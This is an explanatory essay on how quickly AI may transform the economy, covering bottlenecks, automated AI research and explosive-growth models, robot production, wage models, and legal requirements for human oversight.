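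The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will follow the pattern of electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide progress into three stages. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns them into products, and adoption puts the products to use. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the transformation of the economy to take decades. They present this as the median outcome, not a certain one.

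The stages also affect one another. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that slow adoption holds back innovation, because developers have already used most of the internet's useful training data, and future systems will have to learn from being used. Driverless cars improved this way, through years of driving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the long series of steps between a new capability and its effects gives people many chances to intervene.

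In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the idea in a way that leaves more room for fast technical progress. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still believe that the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the models. But they criticise people who identify a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to know whether simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently.

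The months a trial spends finding patients are largely a lag, unlike the months spent watching them. Kapoor and colleagues use "bottleneck" for both kinds of delay, as well as for professional norms and political opposition. Their argument is hard to turn into a forecast because some of those obstacles could disappear within a year of a decision and others might last indefinitely.

Critics of the comparison with electricity make a strong case that AI could spread faster. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors, wire the building and perhaps wait for a power station, whereas people can use AI over the internet on computers they already own. Unlike a motor, an AI system can also help redesign the workplace. It can write the software that connects two old databases, draft new procedures and teach staff to use them, so it might shorten its own adoption lag.

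This reply works well for the cost of getting the technology and for some of the work of reorganising. The software company reached its target of doubling output ten months after the order, which is very quick by the standards of the 1920s. The reply works less well for changes that several people have to accept. In Microsoft's trial, an AI assistant cut the time people spent on email but not the time they spent in meetings. Old systems also remain a burden, judging by the small gain in the software company's older repositories. AI that could reliably rewrite those systems would remove much of that burden.

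Other critics reject the comparison altogether. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People may want that, but it doesn't affect how long firms will take to reorganise.

### How much firms use AI

The answer depends heavily on whether one counts users or hours of use. Narayanan's slides give an older US estimate that 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875%. Both ends of that range imply that people were 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI. If the share of hours rose to 20% and the gain per hour stayed the same, labour productivity would be 5% higher than without AI. Agents that finish whole projects should also raise the gain per hour.

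Surveys of firms have a similar problem. In the British figures Coyle and colleagues presented, a firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its work around AI or bought a few chatbot subscriptions. A similar survey in the 1890s would have counted the Taftville mill as electrified.

National productivity figures had not moved much by the middle of 2026. Few firms were using AI heavily at that point, according to the Federal Reserve staff review. This light use suggests a lag, because a firm that has barely tried AI can't yet know which of its steps need a person. But it doesn't show how large the gains will be once firms reorganise. In 1919, motors already supplied half the power in American factories, yet output per hour had grown by only 12% in ten years. An economist at the time could reasonably have concluded that electricity had little more to offer.

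## The argument that the human steps will be removed

American factories got most of their gain from electricity after 1919, once owners had rebuilt them around it. People who expect AI to remove human bottlenecks think today's firms are at a similar point, and that this time the change will be faster and go further. Their argument has four premises:

1. As other steps get cheaper, the steps that still need people take a growing share of costs, so removing them pays better.
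2. Removing a step doesn't require a machine that can do everything the person did.
3. New firms built around AI will overtake firms that keep their old approvals.
4. AI that does research will solve robotics and whatever other technical problems remain.

The terminal company could eliminate its planning meetings without any advance in robotics, but no machine will rewire old houses until researchers solve some hard problems.

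### The growing reward for removing a human step

The terminal company's shop trial takes two of the project's ten weeks, so removing it would make projects 1.25 times as fast. Once AI has made coding and code review almost instant, a project takes six weeks, and removing the trial would make it 1.5 times as fast. The company then gains more by removing the trial, even though the trial still takes two weeks.

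The reward also grows in a whole economy. In the earlier example of screen work and hands-on care, with σ at 0.3, Baumol's cost disease steadily raised care's share of spending. The table shows how much total output would rise if machines could suddenly provide unlimited care, calculated with the formula for infinitely productive tasks.

| Year | Care's share of spending | Rise in output from unlimited care |
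|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | 88% | about 150% |
| 20 | 98% | over 400% |

Small improvements become more valuable too. A 1% improvement in care raises output by 0.5% at the start and by almost 1% after twenty years.

American farming is a good test of whether people respond to such rewards. In 1964 the government ended the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms for seasonal work. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel examined the results in 2018. Machines picked under 5% of California's processing tomatoes in 1964 and nearly all of them by the end of the decade. Plant breeders had helped by developing a tougher tomato that ripened all at once, so a machine could strip the whole plant in one pass.

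Growers of asparagus and fresh strawberries also lost workers, but they had no comparable machine, so they grew less. People still pick most fresh strawberries by hand sixty years later. Tomato growers responded to the shortage by adopting a working harvester that had been invented before the labourers left. A large reward makes people look for a way to remove a step, but they may not find one.

The reward may also go to somebody who can't remove the step. If the partner bank approved releases automatically, the terminal company would save up to two weeks, but the bank would have to answer for any mistakes. The company would need to pay the bank to take that risk, or find a bank that already does.

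### Four ways round a human step

The strawberry growers needed a machine that could do what a picker does, but firms often have easier options. For example, the terminal company could avoid sending technicians to its shop trials in at least four ways.

| Route | At the terminal company |
|---|---|
| A robot | A robot goes to the shop and loads the new software |
| A less skilled worker guided by AI | A shop assistant loads it, following instructions on a phone |
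| A redesigned product or site | Terminals install software over the internet |
| An automated or abandoned check | Simulated customers replace the trial, or the company skips it for small changes |

Only the robot has to match a technician's hands. Each route has worked somewhere in 2025 or 2026, at least in part.

Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan, which the company announced in 2025, is an example of the first route.

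With AI guidance, nurses have done work that used to require a specialist. Lung ultrasound requires holding the probe in the right place and at the right angle. For *Artificial Intelligence–Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (2025), Baloescu and colleagues had nurses, respiratory therapists and medical assistants scan 176 patients while an AI system showed them how to move the probe. Reviewers judged 98.3% of these scans good enough for diagnosis, about the same share as when specialists scanned the same patients without AI. These staff had also received training, and none scanned without the system, so it is unclear how much of their success came from the guidance.

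A person still has to hold the probe, but many more people can now do it, so the step may stop being a bottleneck. Using AI to instruct people could matter a great deal for physical work, because AI is already good at giving instructions and people can physically carry them out. It helps less when the task requires manual skill, as rewiring does.

Redesigning a product can remove a task that would be hard for a robot. Waymo's solution to taxi doors left open is a car that closes its own doors, rather than a robot that shuts them. But redesign works slowly when the old product lasts a long time. Even if builders made new houses easy for machines to wire, electricians would still be working on the old ones a century later.

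Firms can often automate a check or drop it without any new machine, as the software company did when it cut back human code review. OpenAI went further with the product that shows advertisements in ChatGPT. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex agents wrote all the code, and that OpenAI relied on several layers of testing and reviewed changes in batches. The conference talk is OpenAI's account of its own work with its own tools, and its title describes a $100 million product built in six weeks. The speaker also warned about sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents.

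A government can remove a check that firms cannot drop themselves. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor's decision. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system works alone. The trial excludes riskier drugs such as strong painkillers. Renewals are one of the easiest parts of prescribing to automate, because each repeats a decision that a doctor has already made.

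These cases show that some human steps can be removed before machines match people, but they are a poor guide to how many, because all of them are successes or promising trials and most leave the harder part of the work to a person. Workers handle the items that are awkward for Vulcan, a doctor interprets the lung scan, and another doctor writes the first prescription. If the people doing these remaining tasks have little spare capacity, removing the other steps only moves the bottleneck to them.

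### Firms built around AI

Established firms find it hard to drop old approvals, but a new firm starts without them. If the new firm can sell the same product sooner and at a lower price, customers will move to it, and the old firm will close, which ends its approvals too.

Something like this happened in American retailing in the 1990s. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in 2006 that practically all of the industry's growth in output per worker came from productive new stores replacing less productive ones that closed. But many of the most productive new stores belonged to large national chains, so an established company can also start again with a better process.

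Some young AI firms already have very high revenue per employee. In July 2025, eight months after launching its product, the Swedish company Lovable reported annual recurring revenue (roughly, current monthly subscription revenue multiplied by twelve) of $100 million with 45 employees, or $2.2 million per employee. But Lovable, which sells an AI tool for building apps, pays other companies for the models behind it. If half of its revenue went to them, the remainder would be $1.1 million per employee, which would still be impressive. Demand for AI coding tools was also growing rapidly at the time, so Lovable's figures are weak evidence of what an AI-built hospital supplier could achieve.

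The gap between heavy users of AI and everyone else is large. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, while use in outside organisations is lower and more uneven. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI text as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. The amount of text measures use, not value, and most of the researchers on the study work for OpenAI.

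OpenAI staff seem to find the agents valuable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. But respondents were giving an opinion about a hypothetical trade, and people have overestimated their gains from AI before.

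Evidence on survival is even thinner. About half of new American businesses close within five years, and firms built around today's agents haven't existed that long. A list of today's successful AI firms leaves out earlier ones that failed, such as Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make building an app with AI easy and raised more than $400 million before it became insolvent in May 2025.

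Even successful entrants need time to overtake old firms. Suppose AI-built firms make 2% of an industry's output, and the ratio of their output to the old firms' output doubles every two years. They would overtake the old firms after about eleven years, or in less than six if the ratio doubled every year.

The American economy may also have become less favourable to new firms. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, describes research showing that fewer firms are entering the market, fewer are growing rapidly, and market leaders are pulling away from the rest. It suggests several causes, including slower labour force growth and established companies that use political connections to limit competition. Cheap AI might reverse some of this by letting a few people start a company that once needed fifty.

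Licensing rules can keep such companies out or require them to keep a human step. In May 2025 the solicitors' regulator for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm built around AI that helps small businesses recover unpaid debts. The regulator required the system to get the client's approval before taking a step, barred it from proposing relevant case law because it might invent cases, and held named solicitors responsible for its work. Under these conditions, the firm may still take customers from conventional firms.

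Trust can have the same effect without a law. If shops will buy only terminals that a well-known bank has approved, a new company that makes its internal decisions instantly still waits as long for the bank as the old one does. Competition is best at removing approvals that a firm chose for itself.

### AI that does research

No robot can rewire a house today, but that may matter little if huge numbers of automated researchers will soon be working on the problem.

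Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, examine when research by AI would make economic growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Their model contains two feedback loops:

- In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps the others. Better AI software could help to design chips, for example, and better chips could run more AI researchers.
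- The economic loop is the one in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which higher output pays for more research.

Discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against both loops. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than these diminishing returns.

A simplified version with one field of research shows how the loops combine. It isn't from the paper, which covers several fields that affect one another.

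1. Suppose software improves by 1%. The same computers can then do 1% more AI research. If AI does a share F of all research, and human effort stays the same, total research effort rises by about F%.
2. The better software also raises the economy's output, which pays for M% more computers. Research effort now rises by F × (1 + M)%.
3. Each 1% of extra research effort eventually improves software by R%. A low R means that discoveries are getting harder quickly.

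The first 1% improvement therefore leads to a further improvement of F × (1 + M) × R%. If this is above 1%, each round is bigger than the last and progress accelerates. Suppose AI does all the research (F = 1) and R is 0.8. With no economic loop (M = 0), the result is 0.8% and progress slows down. If M is 0.3, the result is 1.04% and progress accelerates, although neither loop would have been enough alone. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the condition in terms of money, saying that growth explodes when each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

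Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. It assumes that software research is fully automated but that only 5% of tasks in other sectors are. Within six years, it reaches a singularity, the point at which output in the equations becomes infinite. The six years start when software research is fully automated, rather than today.

### How bottlenecks slow automated research

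The simplified calculation assumes that AI research can substitute fairly easily for human research. If research tasks are complements, the tasks humans still do limit total research output. The table shows that limit when σ is 0.3, assuming that AI does unlimited amounts of its tasks and all human researchers move to the remaining ones.

| Share of research tasks done by AI | Most that research effort can rise |
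|---|---|
| 26% | 1.5-fold |
| 50% | 2.7-fold |
| 80% | 10-fold |
| 95% | 72-fold |
| 99% | 720-fold |

If automation stopped at 95% of tasks, research would speed up enormously, but its pace would then level off. Explosive growth requires AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues similarly conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result, provided automation advances fast enough. This condition is demanding because the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate.

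The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings of the work. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. That is above the 1.5-fold limit in the table, presumably because Claude also helps with work that people still lead.

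In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising. The calculation is rough and relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

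People could remain the bottleneck even if the loop gets stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Benjamin Jones to argue that extra computing power for AI researchers becomes less valuable if human labour doesn't grow with it. For example, AI might propose a thousand sensible experiments a day while a few people with good judgement decide which to run. This objection depends on people being better than AI at choosing experiments, and that advantage may not last.

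By OpenAI's estimates, its agents are completing a growing share of long tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Better delegation may explain some of the improvement, because researchers also changed which tasks they gave the agents. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development had come from people. But they also said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage.

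The averages hide large differences between tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. If a new model needs both, progress on the second matters more. According to OpenAI's earlier report, which Fortune (2026) covered in September, people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The last of these is a joint decision, and OpenAI could leave it to people even after agents can do all the research.

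Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic about the speed of automated research and more worried about its consequences. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for R, the return to research effort, in three areas of AI research. If these values held after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Their co-authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Davidson and his colleague Anton Korinek, so the paper isn't independent support for Davidson's model.

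They also describe what could prevent this. AI research needs computers for experiments, and may need more as models grow. A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that there are limits to how much research can happen in parallel. If one experiment's result determines what to try next, ten thousand AI researchers have to wait for it as long as one would.

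Better chips would relieve the shortage of computers, but they require factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* earlier estimated a chance of about 50% that software progress alone would sustain the acceleration, about 65% for progress in chip design alone, and 80% for producing more chips alone. Producing more chips is therefore the most likely of the three to sustain the acceleration, but it involves the most physical work and would probably be the slowest.

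### From AI research to everything else

Faster AI research doesn't automatically solve robotics. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow abilities, such as optimising AI training, and broad abilities useful across the economy. AI could become very good at improving its scores on AI research tasks while learning little about how tightly to grip a patient's arm. An AI researcher can test a change to a program in minutes, but testing a robot's hand takes as long as the hand needs to move.

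Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people at every kind of thinking might not speed up technological progress much, because it would still need to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. But these limits are easy to overstate, because better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, as when Insilico's software helps its chemists choose molecules, and AI might learn to train robots mostly in simulation.

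A good idea also has to spread. One popular explanation for why growth stayed slow while research spending rose is that ideas are getting harder to find. For instance, keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. EIG's essay describes newer work by Teresa Fort and colleagues that disputes this explanation. They followed American firms for more than four decades and found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that ideas still help firms grow. Something that affects all firms alike has held growth back instead. The essay concludes that millions of AI researchers might produce plenty of ideas without producing a boom.

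That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence also supports the other side. If ideas aren't getting harder to find, diminishing returns are weaker than Davidson and colleagues feared, and the technological loop is stronger. The economic loop would be weaker, because ideas that spread slowly raise output slowly and pay for less research. Fort and colleagues also don't identify what is holding firms back, so nobody knows whether AI would ease the problem or worsen it.

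### Whether machines eventually take every task

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) describe a path to full automation that doesn't rely on researchers. In their model, every task produces data as people or machines do it, and the data makes machines better at that task, so workers gradually train the machines that replace them.

The outcome depends on σ and on η, which measures how strongly extra data raises a machine's productivity. Machines eventually take over practically every task if σ is at most 1/η, but the economy may stay only partly automated if σ is higher. If η is 0.5, for example, the threshold for σ is 2. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, and η would then have to be above 3.3 to prevent full automation.

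Complementary tasks create bottlenecks, but they also lead to more automation, because an economy can't do without an essential task and so keeps doing it and producing data about it. If tasks were easy to substitute, firms would do more and more of what machines were already good at, and would never collect enough data on the rest. Full automation also happens at any σ if data from each task helps with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks. Learning to fold towels might help a robot make beds, and making beds might help it lift a patient.

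The last tasks are automated slowly, however. Farboodi and colleagues find that, with a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks done by people falls in proportion to a power of time. For example, if the share were 10% after ten years and fell in proportion to 1/time, it would be 5% after twenty years and wouldn't reach 1% until year 100. If it instead halved every three years, it would fall from 10% to 1% between years 10 and 20. Machines can do the last tasks in the model, but people keep doing them because human labor is still cheaper. When the researchers let the economy build more machines, growth becomes explosive even with strong complements.

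The model assumes that enough data will make a machine productive at any task. That is reasonable for folding towels and probably for lifting patients, but not for providing the partner bank's signature, because more data on past approvals wouldn't make a machine accountable.

### How fast factories could make the robots

Even if researchers solved robotics tomorrow, factories would have to build the robots. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, so about 50,000 is a reasonable figure for the year. Reaching 10 million a year requires output to grow 200-fold, which is 7.6 doublings:

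years needed = years per doubling × log₂(10,000,000 / 50,000)

| Output doubles every | Years to reach 10 million a year |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.8 |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 1 year | 7.6 |
| 18 months | 11.5 |
| 2 years | 15.3 |

The doubling time matters far more than the starting point. If only half of the 50,000 robots were good enough to count, reaching the target with yearly doubling would take one more year. If output doubled every two years instead, reaching it would take almost eight years longer.

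Shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every six months. Growth that fast is easier when a few new factories can double the world's output. Electric car sales started from almost the same number but grew more slowly. Including plug-in hybrids, they rose from about 50,000 in 2011 to just over 10 million in 2022, doubling every 17 months on average. Large subsidies helped, as did companies that already knew how to make cars.

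Production of humanoids could grow faster because they are much smaller than cars. At 60 kg each, 10 million of them weigh about as much as 400,000 cars. AI might also help design and run the factories, and robots could eventually do some of the assembly. But humanoids need many precise motors and gears, and robot makers can't increase output faster than the suppliers of those parts can.

By the time yearly doubling brought output to ten million humanoids a year, factories would have made only about 20 million in total, roughly one for every 180 workers in the world. Another 6.6 years of doubling would bring output to a billion a year, if there were enough materials, energy and customers. Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches its singularity in six years, but the first six years of doubling would bring output only to 3.2 million a year.

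## The argument that some human steps will last, and whom they protect

People might still do some steps even if factories eventually build as many capable robots as anyone wants to buy. A machine might cost more than a person, customers might prefer a person, or a rule might require one, as with the partner bank's signature.

### Three reasons a step might stay human

A human step that survives because people cost less than machines will last only until machines become cheap enough or wages rise enough. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a 2024 study of visual tasks that computers could already do, such as inspecting goods. It estimated that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. However, the study assumed that firms would pay for systems adapted to each task, and renting a general-purpose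 model makes automation much more economical.

Customers' preference for people over AI weakens if their tastes change, if the human version becomes far more expensive, or if they can no longer tell the difference. A rule requiring a human step stops applying if a government repeals it or the work moves to a country that doesn't have it.

| Job | Cost of using a machine | Preference for a person | Rule requiring a person |
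|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten teacher | High: small children need dressing, comforting and separating | Strong among many parents | Often a minimum number of adults per child |
| Judge | Low for reading and drafting | Mixed | Constitutions and statutes give judges the decision |
| Surgeon | High: the work is delicate and mistakes can be permanent | Weak if the machine's patients do better | Medical licensing |
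| Live musician | Almost none, since recordings are cheap | Nearly the whole reason for the job | Rarely any |

The kindergarten teacher is the safest of the four, because even a good, cheap robot would face reluctant parents and staffing laws. The judge is protected mostly by the rule requiring a human judge. The surgeon looks safe today, but that could change quickly. If half as many patients died when robots operated alone, patients would ask for robots, and regulators would find it hard to keep requiring a surgeon.

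A preference for people protects a job only if the person is what the customer is paying for. When sound films arrived in the late 1920s, thousands of American cinema musicians lost their jobs within a few years, although concerts survived. Cinema audiences had come for the film and didn't much mind where the music came from.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that such preferences will protect much. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, never tires and knows the patient perfectly, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to get better, but less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that people watch athletes because the athletes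 are human, so more computing power can't make up for an AI not being human.

### Restrepo's model of work after full automation

Restrepo studies what happens to wages if AI can do everything. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can replace people within a task. The computing power needed to replace one worker at a task is α. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task, including physical ones, and that the economy's computing power grows without limit.

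He then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work, which Restrepo called "accessory work" in a draft from July 2025. Total output can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work also grows or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Output can keep growing without any increase in supplementary work, and the price of that work stays within bounds. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, advancing science, making decisions and policing. He thinks the arts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work may be supplementary. A task is a "bottleneck" in this sense if the economy needs it, whether a person or a machine does it, so the word covers more than the human bottlenecks discussed so far.

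AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. If only people did a bottleneck task, its price would keep rising as the economy grew. Since α is finite, the price would at some point exceed the cost of using computers instead. Supplementary work can stay human forever, because its price may never rise that far.

Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power remains scarce. An employer will pay a worker up to the value of the computing power the worker saves. If 100 workers can each be replaced by one unit of computing power, and each unit produces $50,000 of output a year, an employer will pay each worker up to $50,000 a year.

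| Units of computing power | Total output | Wage per worker | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

The workers' pay never falls, but their share of income shrinks towards zero because the rest of the economy grows. People in supplementary jobs do no better, because employers would replace them if their pay rose above the cost of the computing power needed to do so.

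Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Workers could always set up an AI-free zone and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market their total wages can't fall below what they would earn there. He acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with AI firms for land or energy. Thompson and colleagues add that the comparison starts from an economy with no automation. Today's workers already earn more than they would in that economy because machines do part of the work, and they could lose some of that gain.

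Labour's share of income could take a while to disappear. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a worker required as much computing as a brain does, replacing all 3.6 billion workers in the world would require between 36,000 and 3.6 million times today's capacity. If capacity doubled every year, reaching that level would take 15 to 22 years. But AI already does some tasks with much less computing power than a brain, so the true requirement could be far lower.

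### What changes if one essential task can't be automated

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, splits the tasks into cognitive and physical ones and finds, unlike Restrepo, that labour can keep a constant share of income forever. Restrepo assumes that α is finite for every essential task, whereas Bara allows it to be infinite for some physical ones, meaning that no amount of computing power could ever do them. He gets the same result if computing power stops growing before it can cover all the physical work. Bara says his result follows from dropping Restrepo's assumption that all tasks need the same computing power to automate, but Restrepo makes no such assumption, since α can differ from task to task.

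In Bara's numerical example, output is the square root of cognitive work multiplied by physical work. Physical work needs ten million times as much computing power per worker as cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22% a year.

| | Year 0 | After 11.5 years | After 92 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work automated | No | Yes | Yes |
| Physical work automated | No | No | Yes |
| Labour's share of income | 100% | 50% | Falling to zero |

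Needing an enormous amount of computing power only delays a step's automation. The dates mean little, because the example compares an estimate of the whole world's AI computing power with only half a million workers. If computing power doubled every year, the delay would fall from 11.5 years to 3.3, or from 92 years to 27.

Labour's constant 50% share also comes from the formula, which sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 1. If σ were 0.3 and the physical work could never be automated, Baumol's cost disease would push labour's share back towards 100%.

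Bara's mathematics may describe the work of judges better than that of electricians. An infinite cost is hard to believe for physical work. An electrician's body and brain run on roughly the power of an old light bulb, so a physical system can rewire a house on little power, even if engineers don't yet know how to build one. An infinite cost is more plausible where a rule requires a person, because then no machine qualifies, however good it is. Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary, but if the law says that only a human judge can enforce a contract, and the economy can't grow without enforceable contracts, judging becomes essential work that no amount of computing power can do.

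### Rules that require a person

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law on human oversight, requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that a person can understand the output, override it and stop the system. These include many of the systems used in hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and courts.

These duties don't yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the duty of human oversight. The deadline for systems built into regulated products is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that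 the EU mainly gave itself more time.

Even when it applies, the Act will mostly require that a person be able to intervene, which is weaker than requiring a person to decide each case. One exception is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation has gone further since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. A British law of June 2025 loosened such rules, permitting most automated decisions as long as people can challenge them, and in November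 2025 the European Commission proposed making Article 22 more permissive.

The newest rule is not yet well defined. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the full quote in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

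Enforcement would be difficult in any case. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside whether an officer considered a strike for ten minutes or approved it immediately. If one side suspects the other of skipping the human step to save time, it has a reason to skip it too.

### When a required sign-off becomes a formality

A person can satisfy a rule that requires human review without deciding anything. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. A computer had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed off on the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

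Courts can look past a person's formal approval to how a decision was actually made. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a German agency that calculated credit scores for banks. The agency argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

A sign-off can become a formality because the approver is overloaded or lacks the authority to refuse. It can also become one because the AI improves, even if the approver has plenty of time and full authority. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 decisions, catches half of the AI's mistakes, and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions.

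| AI's error rate | Mistakes without the reviewer | Mistakes with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 590 |
| 2% | 200 | 198 |
| 1% | 100 | 149 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 |

Once the AI's error rate falls below about 2%, this reviewer does more harm than good, and a sensible manager will discourage staff from overruling the system. The human step then remains formally in place but rarely changes a decision. The numbers are invented, and a reviewer who became more reluctant to overrule the AI as it improved would do less harm, but would also change fewer decisions.

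One answer is to have people review only the decisions that somebody contests. If one in ten of those is wrong, the first row of the table applies and the reviewer is useful again. Article 22 provides roughly this when a firm relies on consent. This kind of review helps only people who know that a decision was made and have the energy to complain.

A defendant may want a judge for reasons other than accuracy, such as being heard by someone who can be moved by the case and who can be criticised or removed afterwards. If that is the purpose of the rule, a judge is still needed even when a machine is more accurate, and signing whatever the machine drafts doesn't serve that purpose.

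### Wages

Lasting human steps can protect the pay of the people who do them. In slides from February 2026, Jones gives the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

A few workers can earn high pay while everyone else loses heavily. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people at $50,000 each, and AI takes over everything except an approval that the law reserves for 50 licensed officers. Even if each officer's pay rises to $200,000, the industry's total wage bill falls from $50 million to $10 million.

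The officers earn that much only because the other 950 can't compete for their jobs, just as more than a decade of training limits competition for radiologists' jobs. A rule that requires a licensed specialist therefore helps raise specialists' wages, while a rule that requires only a person, such as a minimum number of adults per kindergarten group, creates more jobs but raises pay less.

Workers can also earn more from a legal requirement for a human than from a limit on what AI can do. In Restrepo's model, workers who do the last task that AI can't yet do earn a premium, which disappears as soon as AI can do it. Where the law requires a person, the cost of using AI doesn't cap the wage, so the premium can last until the law changes. This gives those workers a strong reason to lobby against changing it, whether or not the step still benefits anyone else.

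### The number of jobs

Call centres are a good place to look for effects on jobs, because AI can do much of the work and customers often want a person for the rest. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, finds that worldwide employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The workforce data firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009 show employment lower than a year earlier only in the last eight quarters.

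The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. Revelio found that call-centre employment in middle-income countries used to move in line with other office work. Since the launch of ChatGPT, it has stalled or fallen there while other office work has kept growing, which a general slump would not explain.

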